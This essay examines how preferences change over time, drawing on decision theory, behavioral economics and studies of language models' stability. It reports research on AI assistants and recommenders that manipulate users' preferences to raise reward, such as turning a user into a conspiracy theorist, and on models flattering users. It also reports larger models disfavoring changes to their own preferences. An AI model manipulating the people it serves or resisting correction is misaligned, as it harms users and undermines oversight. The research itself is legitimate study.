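By Dana's present ranking, keeping her preference is worth 1 in both situations, and leaving it open is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. A sophisticated chooser would therefore keep her preference both times, so she would book the holiday without sleeping on it. A rule that favored her later ranking would have her listen to the hawkers. Any rule that uses only the information in the tree recommends the same choice in both situations.

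Spohn suggests that the missing information is whether the later decision point is better or worse than the present one. A person is usually in a better position to decide after learning something or calming down, and in a worse one when she has forgotten something or is in turmoil. He doesn't think this has to be an objective matter, since someone may have learned to trust her rare excitements more than her ordinary sober moods. He doesn't claim to know how to formalize such judgments.

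The potential addict's scores also fit a very different story. Suppose Dana is deciding whether to take piano lessons. She scores taking one lesson and stopping at 10, never starting at 6, and practising every day for years at 0. After one lesson, she scores years of practice at 10 and stopping at 5. Few people would advise her to avoid the piano or to force herself to stop after one lesson, and the naive chooser's path seems good.

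Spohn's other pair of examples is less convincing. In one, a patient has an even chance of having a disease. Treatment is worth 2 if he has it and −2 if he doesn't, while going untreated is worth −10 if he has it and 2 if he doesn't. On average, treatment is worth 0 and going untreated is worth −4. He can also take a free test, which half the time gives no result and otherwise shows for certain whether he is ill. The expected value with the test is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, so he should take it.

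In the other story, a traveller thinks tomorrow's train is equally likely to leave at 8 or at 11. Going early is like treatment, because at worst he waits three hours, and going late is like going untreated, because he may miss the train. He can write both times down or trust his memory. If he trusts his memory, he has a 50% chance of remembering both times, and otherwise he will forget one and feel sure of the other. He should obviously write them down, yet Spohn uses the same decision tree for both stories.

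But in that tree, the agent never becomes sure of something false, which is right for the test but not for forgetting. If what the traveller forgets has nothing to do with when the train leaves, he has a one-in-four chance of feeling sure of 11 o'clock and going late. Going late is then worth −4 on average, and otherwise he goes early, which is worth 0. Trusting his memory is therefore worth −1 and writing the times down is worth 0, so ordinary expected utility gives the right answer in both stories once the probabilities are right.

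Spohn concedes that a more detailed model might separate his examples, but he expects that someone could then build a new pair. The brochure and hawker cases are already hard to separate this way, because Dana's taste in ornaments isn't a belief that could turn out to be false. A modeller could add an outcome such as "buys an ornament after hawkers have worn her down" and give it a low score, but the modeller would then be supplying the judgment that Spohn says is missing.

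### Weighing earlier and later selves

Dana could also give every date some weight. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose Dana counts only two selves, one before trying the drug and one after. If she doesn't try it, her tastes stay the same, so both selves score that outcome at 6.

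| Weight on Dana before trying | Leave it alone | Try it and stop | Become addicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Her best outcome is to try the drug and stop if she gives her earlier self more than a third of the total weight, and to become addicted if she gives it less.

She also has to decide whether the weights change as time passes. Suppose she attaches them to dates, half to the day before she tries the drug and half to the day after. Her averages are then the same on both days, which gives her a single undated ranking, so she tries the drug and stops as planned. This gives the resolute chooser the reason she lacked, since her earlier ranking still counts. But suppose she instead gives 0.8 to her present self, whichever day it is. After trying the drug, she scores stopping at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 and addiction at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2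 × 0 = 8. Her ranking still depends on the date, and she keeps taking the drug.

Averaging also requires a way to compare one self's utilities with another's. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by 3 doesn't change her choices. If we triple the utilities Dana has after trying the drug, she scores stopping at 15 and addiction at 30. With equal weights, the averages become 12.5 for stopping and 15 for addiction, so the advice reverses even though neither self's ranking has changed.

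Economists face the same problem when they add up different people's utilities. They could score everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0, but then a mild preference would count as much as a desperate one. Dana might look for something that matters equally to her on both dates, such as avoiding a migraine, and measure everything else against it. But she would have to assume that the drug hadn't changed how much she minds migraines.

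In an example from *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024), an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, each friend gets a score for how often the group has eaten the kind of food that friend prefers. The assistant's score is the product of all these numbers rather than their average, as if each friend at each check were a separate person.

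With two friends and twenty dinners, alternating between their favorites gives scores of 5 and 5 at the first check, after ten dinners, and 10 and 10 at the second, after all twenty. The product of the four scores is 2,500. Ten dinners for one friend followed by ten for the other also ends at 10 and 10, but the product is 0 because one friend has a score of 0 at the first check. Klassen and colleagues mention that the designer could instead combine each person's scores over time and then combine the results across people, or combine across people first and then over time.

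Multiplying Dana's earlier and later scores helps with the problem of comparing scales. Once she has tried the drug, stopping scores 10 × 5 = 50 and addiction 0 × 10 = 0, and tripling her later scores leaves stopping ahead, by 150 to 0. But the ranking now depends on where the zero point is set. Adding 20 to both of her earlier scores doesn't change how she compared the outcomes, but it puts addiction ahead, with 20 × 10 = 200 against 30 × 5 = 150 for stopping.

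### Aligned with whom, and when?

Someone who acts on Dana's behalf also has to decide which of her rankings to follow. Worley's *Values, Valence, and Alignment* ends by defining what it means for an AI system to be aligned with a person. The definition compares the system's utility function with the person's preference function, which gives each world state its combined valence. Roughly, the system is aligned if the two functions order the possible states the same way. Worley thinks the definition needn't mention how the person and the system model each other, because each function already reflects how its owner sees the world.

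But a person's valence depends on the state she is in, so her preference function needs a date. Write Pₜ for Dana's preference function on date t and U for the system's utility function. The system is aligned with Dana as she is on date t if, for any states x and y,

U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when Pₜ(x) ≥ Pₜ(y).

Dana ranks the gym and the sofa differently on Monday and Friday, so a system that is aligned with her on Monday and never changes will be misaligned by Friday. To complete the definition, a designer has to choose her preferences on one date, combine her preferences from several dates, or let U change as she does.

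An assistant whose U changes with her would book a non-refundable class for her on Monday and cancel it on Friday, making her naive choices for her. It could also influence what she wants by Friday.

### Changing preferences in a decision process

Carroll and colleagues study this situation with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, their model of people who change while an AI system is helping them. Each cognitive state in the model has its own reward function, and a policy is optimal for a state if it maximises total reward as measured by that state's function. The process is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach.

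In their opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. The assistant can respect what she wanted then or what she wants now. In a second version, the assistant prevents this conflict by soothing Alice's worries about her health. Its training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her would satisfy her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling happy about it, though this result would have horrified her at the start.

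Standard methods treat Alice's preferences as static, so designers maximise a sum of rewards without specifying which version of Alice should judge each step. That choice is instead determined by how they collect their data. Carroll and colleagues work through several cases.

A recommender system that learns from clicks is rewarded according to the user's preferences at the time of each click. It may therefore maximise its total reward by changing her into someone who clicks more. In one paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at 100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. Over ten steps, exposing him every time scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the system maximises its total reward by turning him into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one.

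They prove a more general result for a simple case in which the person has two possible reward functions and can't go back once she has changed. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then over a long enough period the best policy is to change her. For example, suppose a system loses 30 points once by unsettling Dana, but her usual daily score then rises from 5 to 6. The system recovers the loss after 30 days, so it would unsettle her if it planned a year ahead but not if it planned only a week ahead.

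Other designers first learn a person's reward function and then train a system to maximise it. The system can't alter that function by changing her mind later, but it has an incentive to keep her as she was, or at least to go on acting as if she hadn't changed. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learned his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers, it will draw him back in. Learning his preferences again every few months may not help, because by then he may ask for more conspiracy theories.

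Companies train many chatbots by having people compare finished answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles scoring a whole conversation by the preferences a person has at the end. A chatbot can then score higher by shifting the person's preferences in its favor during the conversation. The researchers suggest this may help explain why some chatbots flatter their users.

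### Eight ways to choose the judge

Designers could instead choose openly whose ranking should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last column of the table below gives the best policy for Bob under each objective over ten steps, assuming he doesn't start as a conspiracy theorist.

| Objective | Ranking used to score each step | Best policy with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the one he has at that step | convert him |
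| Final reward | the one he ends up with | convert him |
| Initial reward | the one he started with | do nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | the one he would have had at that step without the system | do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | the one he has at that step, but the system may not alter how his rankings develop | do nothing |
| Myopic reward | the one he has now, ignoring all later steps | do nothing |
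| Privileged reward | one that the designer considers correct | depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | all of them, and none may judge the result worse than doing nothing | do nothing |

Most of these objectives protect Bob, but they fail elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He won't pursue it unless his assistant encourages him, and once he is a poet he will hate it. Under the initial reward, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then score each further step at −10. The natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing.

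The myopic reward encourages clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces the reader's trust in the site tomorrow, so a system that optimizes only for today will always choose it. The risk of clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning period is safe in general, because a longer one gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from that influence, while a shorter one leaves out long-term harms.

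The designer chooses the privileged reward, so this approach depends on that choice being good. Carroll and colleagues classify Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" as a privileged reward. It is roughly the proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If Byrnes is right that reflection can reach different conclusions depending on where it starts, the designer would also have to choose the date from which it starts.

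That leaves the two cautious objectives. The constrained one rules out all influence, so a tutor couldn't change what a pupil enjoys reading. ParetoUD permits influence if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every ranking the person could reach. Dana's assistant couldn't book the gym on her behalf, because that is worse than doing nothing under her Friday ranking, but it could find a physiotherapist for her knee if she would welcome that every day. But if someone could come to want almost anything, almost any action is worse than doing nothing under at least one of their possible rankings. For Bob, the only policy ParetoUD permits is to do nothing.

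Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes the person, though no real designer knows all this. They argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even with perfect information. Their examples are also very simple, but one simple failure is enough to show that an objective isn't safe everywhere.

They also notice something close to Spohn's point. The influence can seem welcome if the same numbers describe a different story. Suppose Bob is depressed and the system urges him to go for walks. He hates the first one and is glad of all the later ones. Many people would now want the system to go ahead.

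They suggest that it might help if a person's reward function could score changes from one reward function to another. Bob could then say that he would welcome recovering from depression but not becoming a conspiracy theorist. Such scores could supply the judgment that Spohn found missing. But Bob might give different scores after the change, so the designer would still have to decide when to ask him.

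### When to take the sample

Stuart Armstrong's research agenda would combine time-indexed comparisons into a timeless utility function. Worley notes that Armstrong's underlying model describes a person's values at a particular time and does not account for values that persist. Armstrong recommends assessing people over a period of time, but the result can depend on which period is chosen.

Suppose a researcher asks Dana each day how strongly she prefers the gym or the sofa for Friday evening. From Monday to Thursday she prefers the gym by 2 points, and on Friday she prefers the sofa by 6. Over the whole week, the gym wins 8 to 6. If the researcher starts on Wednesday, the sofa wins 6 to 4. Neither period is the obvious one to use, and adding more weeks would help only if Dana's preferences didn't drift in the meantime.

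If Dana consistently wants to follow the judgment she makes on Mondays, Armstrong's method can use that meta-preference to settle the matter. Lucas Perry, introducing a podcast interview he hosted about the agenda, describes human values as changeable, manipulable, under-defined and contradictory. Manipulation is a particular danger for a method that samples preferences during a known period. If a gym chain advertised heavily that week, it could have a lasting effect on the resulting function, because nobody planned to update it.

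### Standards in place of preferences

Another response is to stop asking which of a person's rankings an assistant should satisfy. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the usual approach "preferentist", meaning that a system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy her preferences as well as possible. They object that this assumes her preferences are static, complete, and independent of context and other people, and that the meaning of alignment becomes unclear once her preferences change or conflict.

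They also hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a utility function records the result but not how the person reached it. If Alice wants fast food because her doctor has told her she can relax her diet, her new request rests on better information than the old one. If she wants it because she has had a miserable day, it may be the kind of request she told the assistant to refuse. An assistant that knows only her two rankings can't distinguish these cases, but one that asks for her reasons often can.

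Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, so a system with a narrow task should meet the standards for that task and a general assistant should act as a good assistant would. Human roles already come with rules about whether to follow a person's earlier or later preferences. A waiter brings what the customer orders now, whatever she said last week about her diet. Some casinos let gamblers sign up to be turned away, and keep refusing them even if they later ask to be let in. The waiter follows the customer's latest preference and the casino follows the gambler's earlier one, and neither has to work out which preference is the true one.

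This partly answers Spohn, because the role supplies information that the decision tree lacks. Relying on the role works best where people have had time to develop a rule. There is no settled practice for an assistant that orders Alice's food, reads her medical records and talks to her every day, and the standards for a waiter, a doctor and a friend would require different things of it.

Standards change too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, but people who agree to them this year may reject them in ten. Klassen and colleagues point out that the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable, also shifts over time, and that AI systems could help shift it by changing what enough people think. They add that less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give a system a reason to make people more alike.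 An agreed standard has one advantage over a ranking because it can include a procedure for changing it, as many constitutions do.

Criticism of preferences has continued since then. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) questions the common assumption that a system that matches people's preferences also matches their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* builds on the critique of preferentism with a review of 94 papers, most of which don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. This risks reducing complicated, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options.

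The review also reports that researchers are replacing human annotators with synthetic data and with language models that judge other models' answers. It warns that this could close off ways for people to contest the values in these systems. The change could also tie the systems to people's preferences as of a particular date, without anyone choosing that date. If an annotator changes her mind, her answers will change too, but a model that judges in her place will keep applying what it learned from older data until someone retrains it.

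## Evidence from people and language models

If an annotator answers the same question differently a year later, she may have changed her mind, or she may have had no firm opinion either time. Her answer can also change for several other reasons while her ranking of the options stays the same.

Suppose Dana picks the gym on Monday and the sofa on Friday. Her preferences may not have changed. If she is close to indifferent, her answers may vary randomly. Someone may have worded Friday's question differently or listed the sofa first. She may have learned something about her knee. Or she may be tired, which a single ranking can allow for. To rule out these explanations, a researcher needs to ask her several times on the same day, ask about the same options on a later day, and know what she learned in between, but few experiments do all three.

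### Snacks chosen a week ahead

In a study published in 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked about 200 workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some snacks were healthy, such as fruit, and others were unhealthy, such as chocolate bars. The researchers asked some workers just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and promised delivery at one of those two times of day. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

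| | Delivery when hungry | Delivery after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

A timeless ranking can explain why the columns differ, because a chocolate bar on an empty stomach and a chocolate bar after lunch are different outcomes. The difference between the rows is harder to explain, because the workers within each column chose among the same snacks for the same time, and only their hunger at the date of evaluation differed. Still, each worker was in only one of the four groups, so the table doesn't show anyone changing her mind. The hungry workers may also have overestimated how hungry they would be in a week, which would mean they had a mistaken belief, not a different ranking.

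A week later, Read and van Leeuwen surprised the workers by letting them choose again. Across all the groups, 49% had picked a healthy snack in advance, but only 17% picked one on the day. Economists often cite this as an example of people reversing their preferences over time.

### What a switch can prove

Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that someone with a single unchanging utility function could produce the same pattern. Suppose Dana feels normal on 80% of days and prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 point. On the other 20%, she feels so full that she prefers the healthy one by 5. When she orders a week ahead, she doesn't know which kind of day it will be, so she chooses the healthy snack, which is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 points. When the day comes, she switches to the unhealthy snack 80% of the time.

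Suppose that 35% of the workers are like Dana, and the other 65% have the same tastes but know a week ahead how they will feel. In advance, all of the 35% and a fifth of the rest choose the healthy snack, which makes 48% of all workers. On the day, only 20% choose it. These figures are close to the real ones, and everyone who switches moves to the unhealthy snack.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that this kind of explanation is nearly always available. Their main theorem covers options that lie on a line, such as how much work to do today, where a person has one favorite amount and likes others less the further they are from it. A researcher who knows the person's full advance ranking can rule out an unchanging utility function only if the person prefers X to Y in advance and then Y to X every time.

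Suppose Dana orders a healthy snack in advance but sticks with it on only 1% of days, switching to an unhealthy one on the rest. If she prefers the healthy snack by 100 points on the days she keeps it, and the unhealthy snack by 1 point on the others, the healthy snack's average lead is 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01, so a fixed utility function could produce her choices. Such a large difference in strength may be implausible, but her choices don't show how strong her preferences are. The same data could also come from someone whose utility function does change, so switching doesn't establish whether hers is fixed.

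The problem remains when researchers record amounts instead of yes-or-no choices. Economists often measure bias towards the present with a number, β, that multiplies the value of everything after today. A β of 1 means no bias, and a lower β means a stronger bias. In one of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, a person plans to divide her spending equally between two dates. When the first date arrives, she is equally likely to spend 5/7 of the money or 1/3 of it.

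Suppose her pleasure grows with the logarithm of what she spends, her need for money averages 1 both now and later, and she learns only how much she needs now. The ratio of what she spends now to what she leaves is then her present need divided by β. This ratio is 5/2 or 1/2, which averages 3/2, so β is 2/3 and she is biased towards the present. If she instead learns only how much she will need later, the ratio of what she leaves to what she spends is β times her later need. This ratio is 2/5 or 2, which averages 1.2, so β is 1.2 and she is biased towards the future. If she gets a suitable mixture of both kinds of news, β can be exactly 1.

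In 2015, Augenblick and colleagues had people divide tasks between two dates and later revise the division. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that, if needs could vary on both dates, the results are consistent with any average β from 0.66 to 1.12, even after excluding the most extreme fifth of the estimates.

An experimenter can do better by asking how much money Dana would give up for her preferred snack. If the money is a small sum she would receive much later, its value to her shouldn't depend on how full she is today. With one unchanging utility function and accurate expectations, the price she names in advance must equal the average price she names on the day. Suppose she would pay $1 for the healthy snack in advance, but on the day she would pay $1 for the unhealthy one 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time. On the day, then, the healthy snack is worth an average of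 only 20 cents more to her. This mismatch rules out an unchanging utility function unless she misjudged how often she would feel full.

If a lasting bias caused the switches, the same people should switch each time. In a food-delivery experiment by Sadoff and colleagues, the correlation between people's switches on two occasions was only 0.2 to 0.33. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that stable differences between people can explain, about 4% to 11%. Most of the rest presumably came from temporary states and new information, which a timeless ranking can handle if its outcomes include them.

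### The same payments four weeks later

Halevy tested his students for time consistency by repeating the same choice of payments four weeks later. On the first day they had also chosen between an immediate payment and one a week later, so he could test stationarity separately.

At least half of the students were time consistent. Three quarters of these also made stationary choices, according to the published paper. Gerber and Rohde give the share as two thirds, based on an earlier draft. About half of the time-inconsistent students had made stationary choices. A questionnaire given on one day would therefore have misclassified many students in both directions.

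Gerber and Rohde explain how someone can be consistent without being stationary. Suppose Dana has $100 to spend this week and will have $225 a week from next week, when she starts a job. She doesn't discount the future, and her pleasure from spending is the square root of the amount. An extra $100 this week adds √200 − √100 = 4.1, while an extra $110 next week adds √335 − √225 = 3.3, so she takes the $100. In weeks 4 and 5 she will have $225 each week, so an extra $100 in week 4 adds 3.0 and an extra $110 in week 5 adds 3.3, and she prefers to wait. She still prefers to wait when week 4 arrives, because she has one undated ranking throughout.

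The students whose answers changed after four weeks provide better evidence against a timeless ranking than any one-day questionnaire could. But Strack and Taubinsky's argument applies to them too. A student who chose to wait and then took the earlier payment may have become more impatient, or she may have had an unexpected bill.

### How much people expect to change

Deeper values may take longer than weeks to change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger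 predicted.

In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band perform in ten years, while others would pay only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago perform now.

Part of the gap could come from asking people for a single best guess. Suppose Dana rates the importance of tradition at 4 out of 7, and thinks that in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6. Her best guess is 4, so she predicts no change, but the average size of the change she expects is (2 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1.33 points. If a thousand people like her answer again ten years later, they will report changes averaging about 1.33 points, even though they all judged their chances of changing correctly. People may also misremember what they used to value. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues could compare the answers with a survey that had tested the same adults twice,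 about ten years apart, but that doesn't check people's memories of their values.

The study is therefore stronger evidence that people think their values have changed than that they underestimate future change. Some of the changes they remember may also not be changes of ranking. For example, a person might value tradition more because she has learned what it does for her family.

### Three rankings in rotation

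Researchers often ask people the same questions many times and combine the answers, which can make a changing ranking look irrational. This could happen if, for example, Dana has a different ranking on each of three days.

| Day | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | gym | walk | sofa |
| Tuesday | walk | sofa | gym |
| Wednesday | sofa | gym | walk |

Her ranking of the gym, the walk and the sofa is transitive every day, but it changes from day to day. She prefers the gym to the walk on two days out of three, the walk to the sofa on two days out of three, and the sofa to the gym on two days out of three. Someone who saw only these totals would wrongly conclude that she has cyclic preferences.

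*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter et al., 2011) made this point about an experiment by Amos Tversky and more than 20 other studies. It proposed testing whether some mixture of transitive rankings could produce the combined answers. For example, a transitive ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "the gym beats the walk", "the walk beats the sofa" and "the sofa beats the gym". If every answer comes from some transitive ranking, the shares of answers that agree with each statement can therefore add up to at most 2. Dana's shares are ⅔ + ⅔ + ⅔ = 2, so she just passes. If each share were 80%, the total would be 2.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could explain it. The paper found that much of the data that seemed to show cyclic preferences was compatible with transitive ones.

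In a comment published the same year, Michael Birnbaum objected that their statistical test treats each answer as an independent draw from a fixed mixture. People who keep a ranking for a while violate this assumption, because their answers on a given day are correlated. He also argued that the totals leave out the most important evidence, the pattern of answers within each session.

Three people with identical totals show why. The Dana in the table never gives answers that form a cycle within a single day. A second person picks one of the same three rankings at random before each answer, so her answers on a given day form a cycle with probability (⅔)³ + (⅓)³ = ⅓. A third person's answers form a cycle every day. On two days out of three she prefers the gym to the walk, the walk to the sofa and the sofa to the gym, and on the remaining day she reverses all three preferences. Her totals are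 also two thirds each, so she still passes the test.

Even Birnbaum's comparison only shows whether answers from the same session are related. A researcher also has to keep track of the order of the sessions to find out whether a ranking changes over time.

### Fitting one utility function to a language model

A language model can answer thousands of such questions without getting tired or remembering its earlier answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this to measure the preferences of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and made it choose one. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

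They fitted a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and each has a variance of ½, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

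The fitted utilities predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. If a coin toss had decided the preference within each pair, 25% of sets would have formed one.

A good fit doesn't show that the ranking stays the same over time. A model that preferred x on odd days and y on even days would choose each half the time, and Thurstone's formula would fit these choices perfectly by giving x and y equal averages. If a model almost always gives the same answer, its ranking could have changed less without being noticed, but only during the period when it was being questioned.

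Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve. They resemble the human answers that violate stationarity, and they have the same limitation, because nobody asked GPT-4o again when the later date arrived.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which the model's own preferences had been reversed. Larger models tended to rate these futures lower when the reversed preference was strong. This resembles the realistic agent's refusal to rewrite its utility function, though Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models actively resist being changed.

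### Choices that don't affect effort

A ranking that predicts a model's choices may not predict anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices. They then gave each model writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and said that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Half the time this was an outcome the model had ranked high, and half the time one it had ranked low.

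Other models judged the work without being told which outcome was on offer. They chose the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The tasks did leave room for extra effort, since the judges chose the resulting work 76.8% of the time when the researchers simply urged the models to do well.

*Utility Engineering* reports a closer connection for open-ended choices, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But this still only tests which option the models choose. On the dispositional account, these models have a stable disposition to choose one outcome over another when asked, but no apparent disposition to work harder for it. A timeless ranking could therefore describe their choices well but predict their other behavior poorly.

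### Rewording and reordering

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed when the questions were altered in ways that shouldn't matter. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased them, and replaced the labels A and B with others. The rankings stayed highly correlated.

The order of the options sometimes determined the choice. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by picking the first option when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better. Someone who asked the $3,000 question once in each order would see a reversal caused by the measurement rather than by a change in the model's preferences.

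Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found inconsistencies that remain when wording and order are held fixed. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking plus independent random noise, it must prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues tested seven models on four sets of 50 items, and in nearly every case the violations of this rule were too large for any single noisy ranking to explain. In one cycle, when asked whom a runaway car should kill, a model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

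A mixture of several rankings predicted held-back choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, and sometimes much better. For the runaway-car dilemmas, a single ranking was enough to fit one model's answers, while fitting another's took the equivalent of nearly five, and fitting human answers took about 2.6.

These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's 94.4% for two reasons. The two teams asked about different things, and a fitted ranking counts as correct on a pair if it predicts the more common answer, so it can score well while getting the answer frequencies wrong.

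The mixture resembles Dana's three rankings, but it isn't evidence that anything changed. The models' parameters, the numbers set during training, were the same for every question, so each model had all its rankings available at once. Several rankings also don't always mean several sets of values, because mixtures appeared even in the two of the four tasks that had correct answers. One model placed Denver third among American cities by population in some of its rankings and forty-first in another, which is an error about Denver rather than a difference in values. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise affecting several comparisons together could look like a mixture, which is close to Birnbaum's objection about independence.

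*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single stable utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce the average judgments of language models that put numbers on preferences. It notes that a pass would apply only to the items and wordings tested.

### Long contexts and long tasks

A model's answers also depend on the text before the question. Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions after long software-engineering material, revealing more of it in ten steps, and found almost no drift in the utilities of the seven outcomes they tracked. But the material was unrelated to the choices, and reading it is different from spending hours on a task whose results might change the model's later choices.

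Conversation has more effect. In *Model vs. User* (2026), models expressed a value strongly in their first reply and then more mildly, moving towards the user's level, even when nobody was trying to steer them. *AMEL* (2026) tests a simpler influence by showing a model 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, 90% of them "yes" or 90% "no", before asking for a new one. The effect didn't keep growing with the number of earlier verdicts. In *Drift No More?* (2025), how far models strayed from a user's instructions also leveled off over a long conversation, and reminders of the goal reduced the drift. However, straying from someone else's instructions differs from changing one's own preferences.

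The shift in *Model vs. User* has a direction, so it is not just random noise. It fits the state-dependent model, where the conversation so far is the state, as hunger is for Dana. A new conversation resets the state, and the rule that turns a conversation into a reply never changes. But predicting the tenth reply still requires knowing what came before it, so a ranking measured in the first reply could be misleading.

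### The same questions for thirty days

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) comes closest to the design that Dana's case requires. Vasilyev put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The chatbots scored the long-term effect on the United States of 40 presidential actions, from −5 to +5, and of 15 possible reforms. The two runs each day used identical prompts, and the order of the items changed daily.

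The table gives the average differences for the presidential actions. The first three rows leave out Mistral's chatbot, whose system changed during the month.

| Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Added by moving to the next day, with a new order | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Added over the following 24 days | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |

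(Two settings of one model, Claude Opus 5, differed from each other by only 0.38.)

Most of the variation appeared within a single day, so it was noise. Vasilyev attributes the next day's jump mainly to the new order, since one more day of news could hardly change a judgment about something done years earlier. Only the slow drift over the rest of the month might reflect a change in the judgments. Without the second run each day, an observer comparing the first day with the last could have mistaken all the variation for drift.

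Larger shifts came from changes to the service. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its scores changed on exactly those days. Mistral's scores shifted in the middle of the month, when its interface changed, and didn't shift back. A user who thought the chatbot had changed its mind may have been talking to a different system under the same name, with little or no sign of the change on the screen.

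Vasilyev's questions also involve predicting what a policy will do, so a new score may reflect a new belief about the policy's effects. His method would work equally well for choices between outcomes.

### Further training

Developers change models deliberately by training them further. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at many points during training and asked each copy 550 questions about values. They collected five answers to every question, and another model classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

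The largest shifts came early, while the models were learning to imitate example answers. One Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and this shift happened within the first 9% of that stage. The same starting model, trained on a different set of examples, became only 1 point more likely to give a neutral answer and 15 points more likely to give a supportive one.

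This change is in the system itself, and it is too large and too dependent on the training data to be sampling noise. The questions stayed the same, and the two sets of examples moved the same starting model in different directions. This is the clearest case here for indexing a model's expressed values by time. However, a stance on immigration isn't a full ranking of outcomes, and training may change what a model believes as well as what it favors.

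Training on people's comparisons of answers usually comes next. With a standard set of comparisons, this stage moved most stances by 20 points or less, though one method raised support for action on climate change by 27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effects to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed nearly the same values. When they built pairs of answers that clearly disagreed, this stage could also reshape a model's values, and the result depended on the training method.
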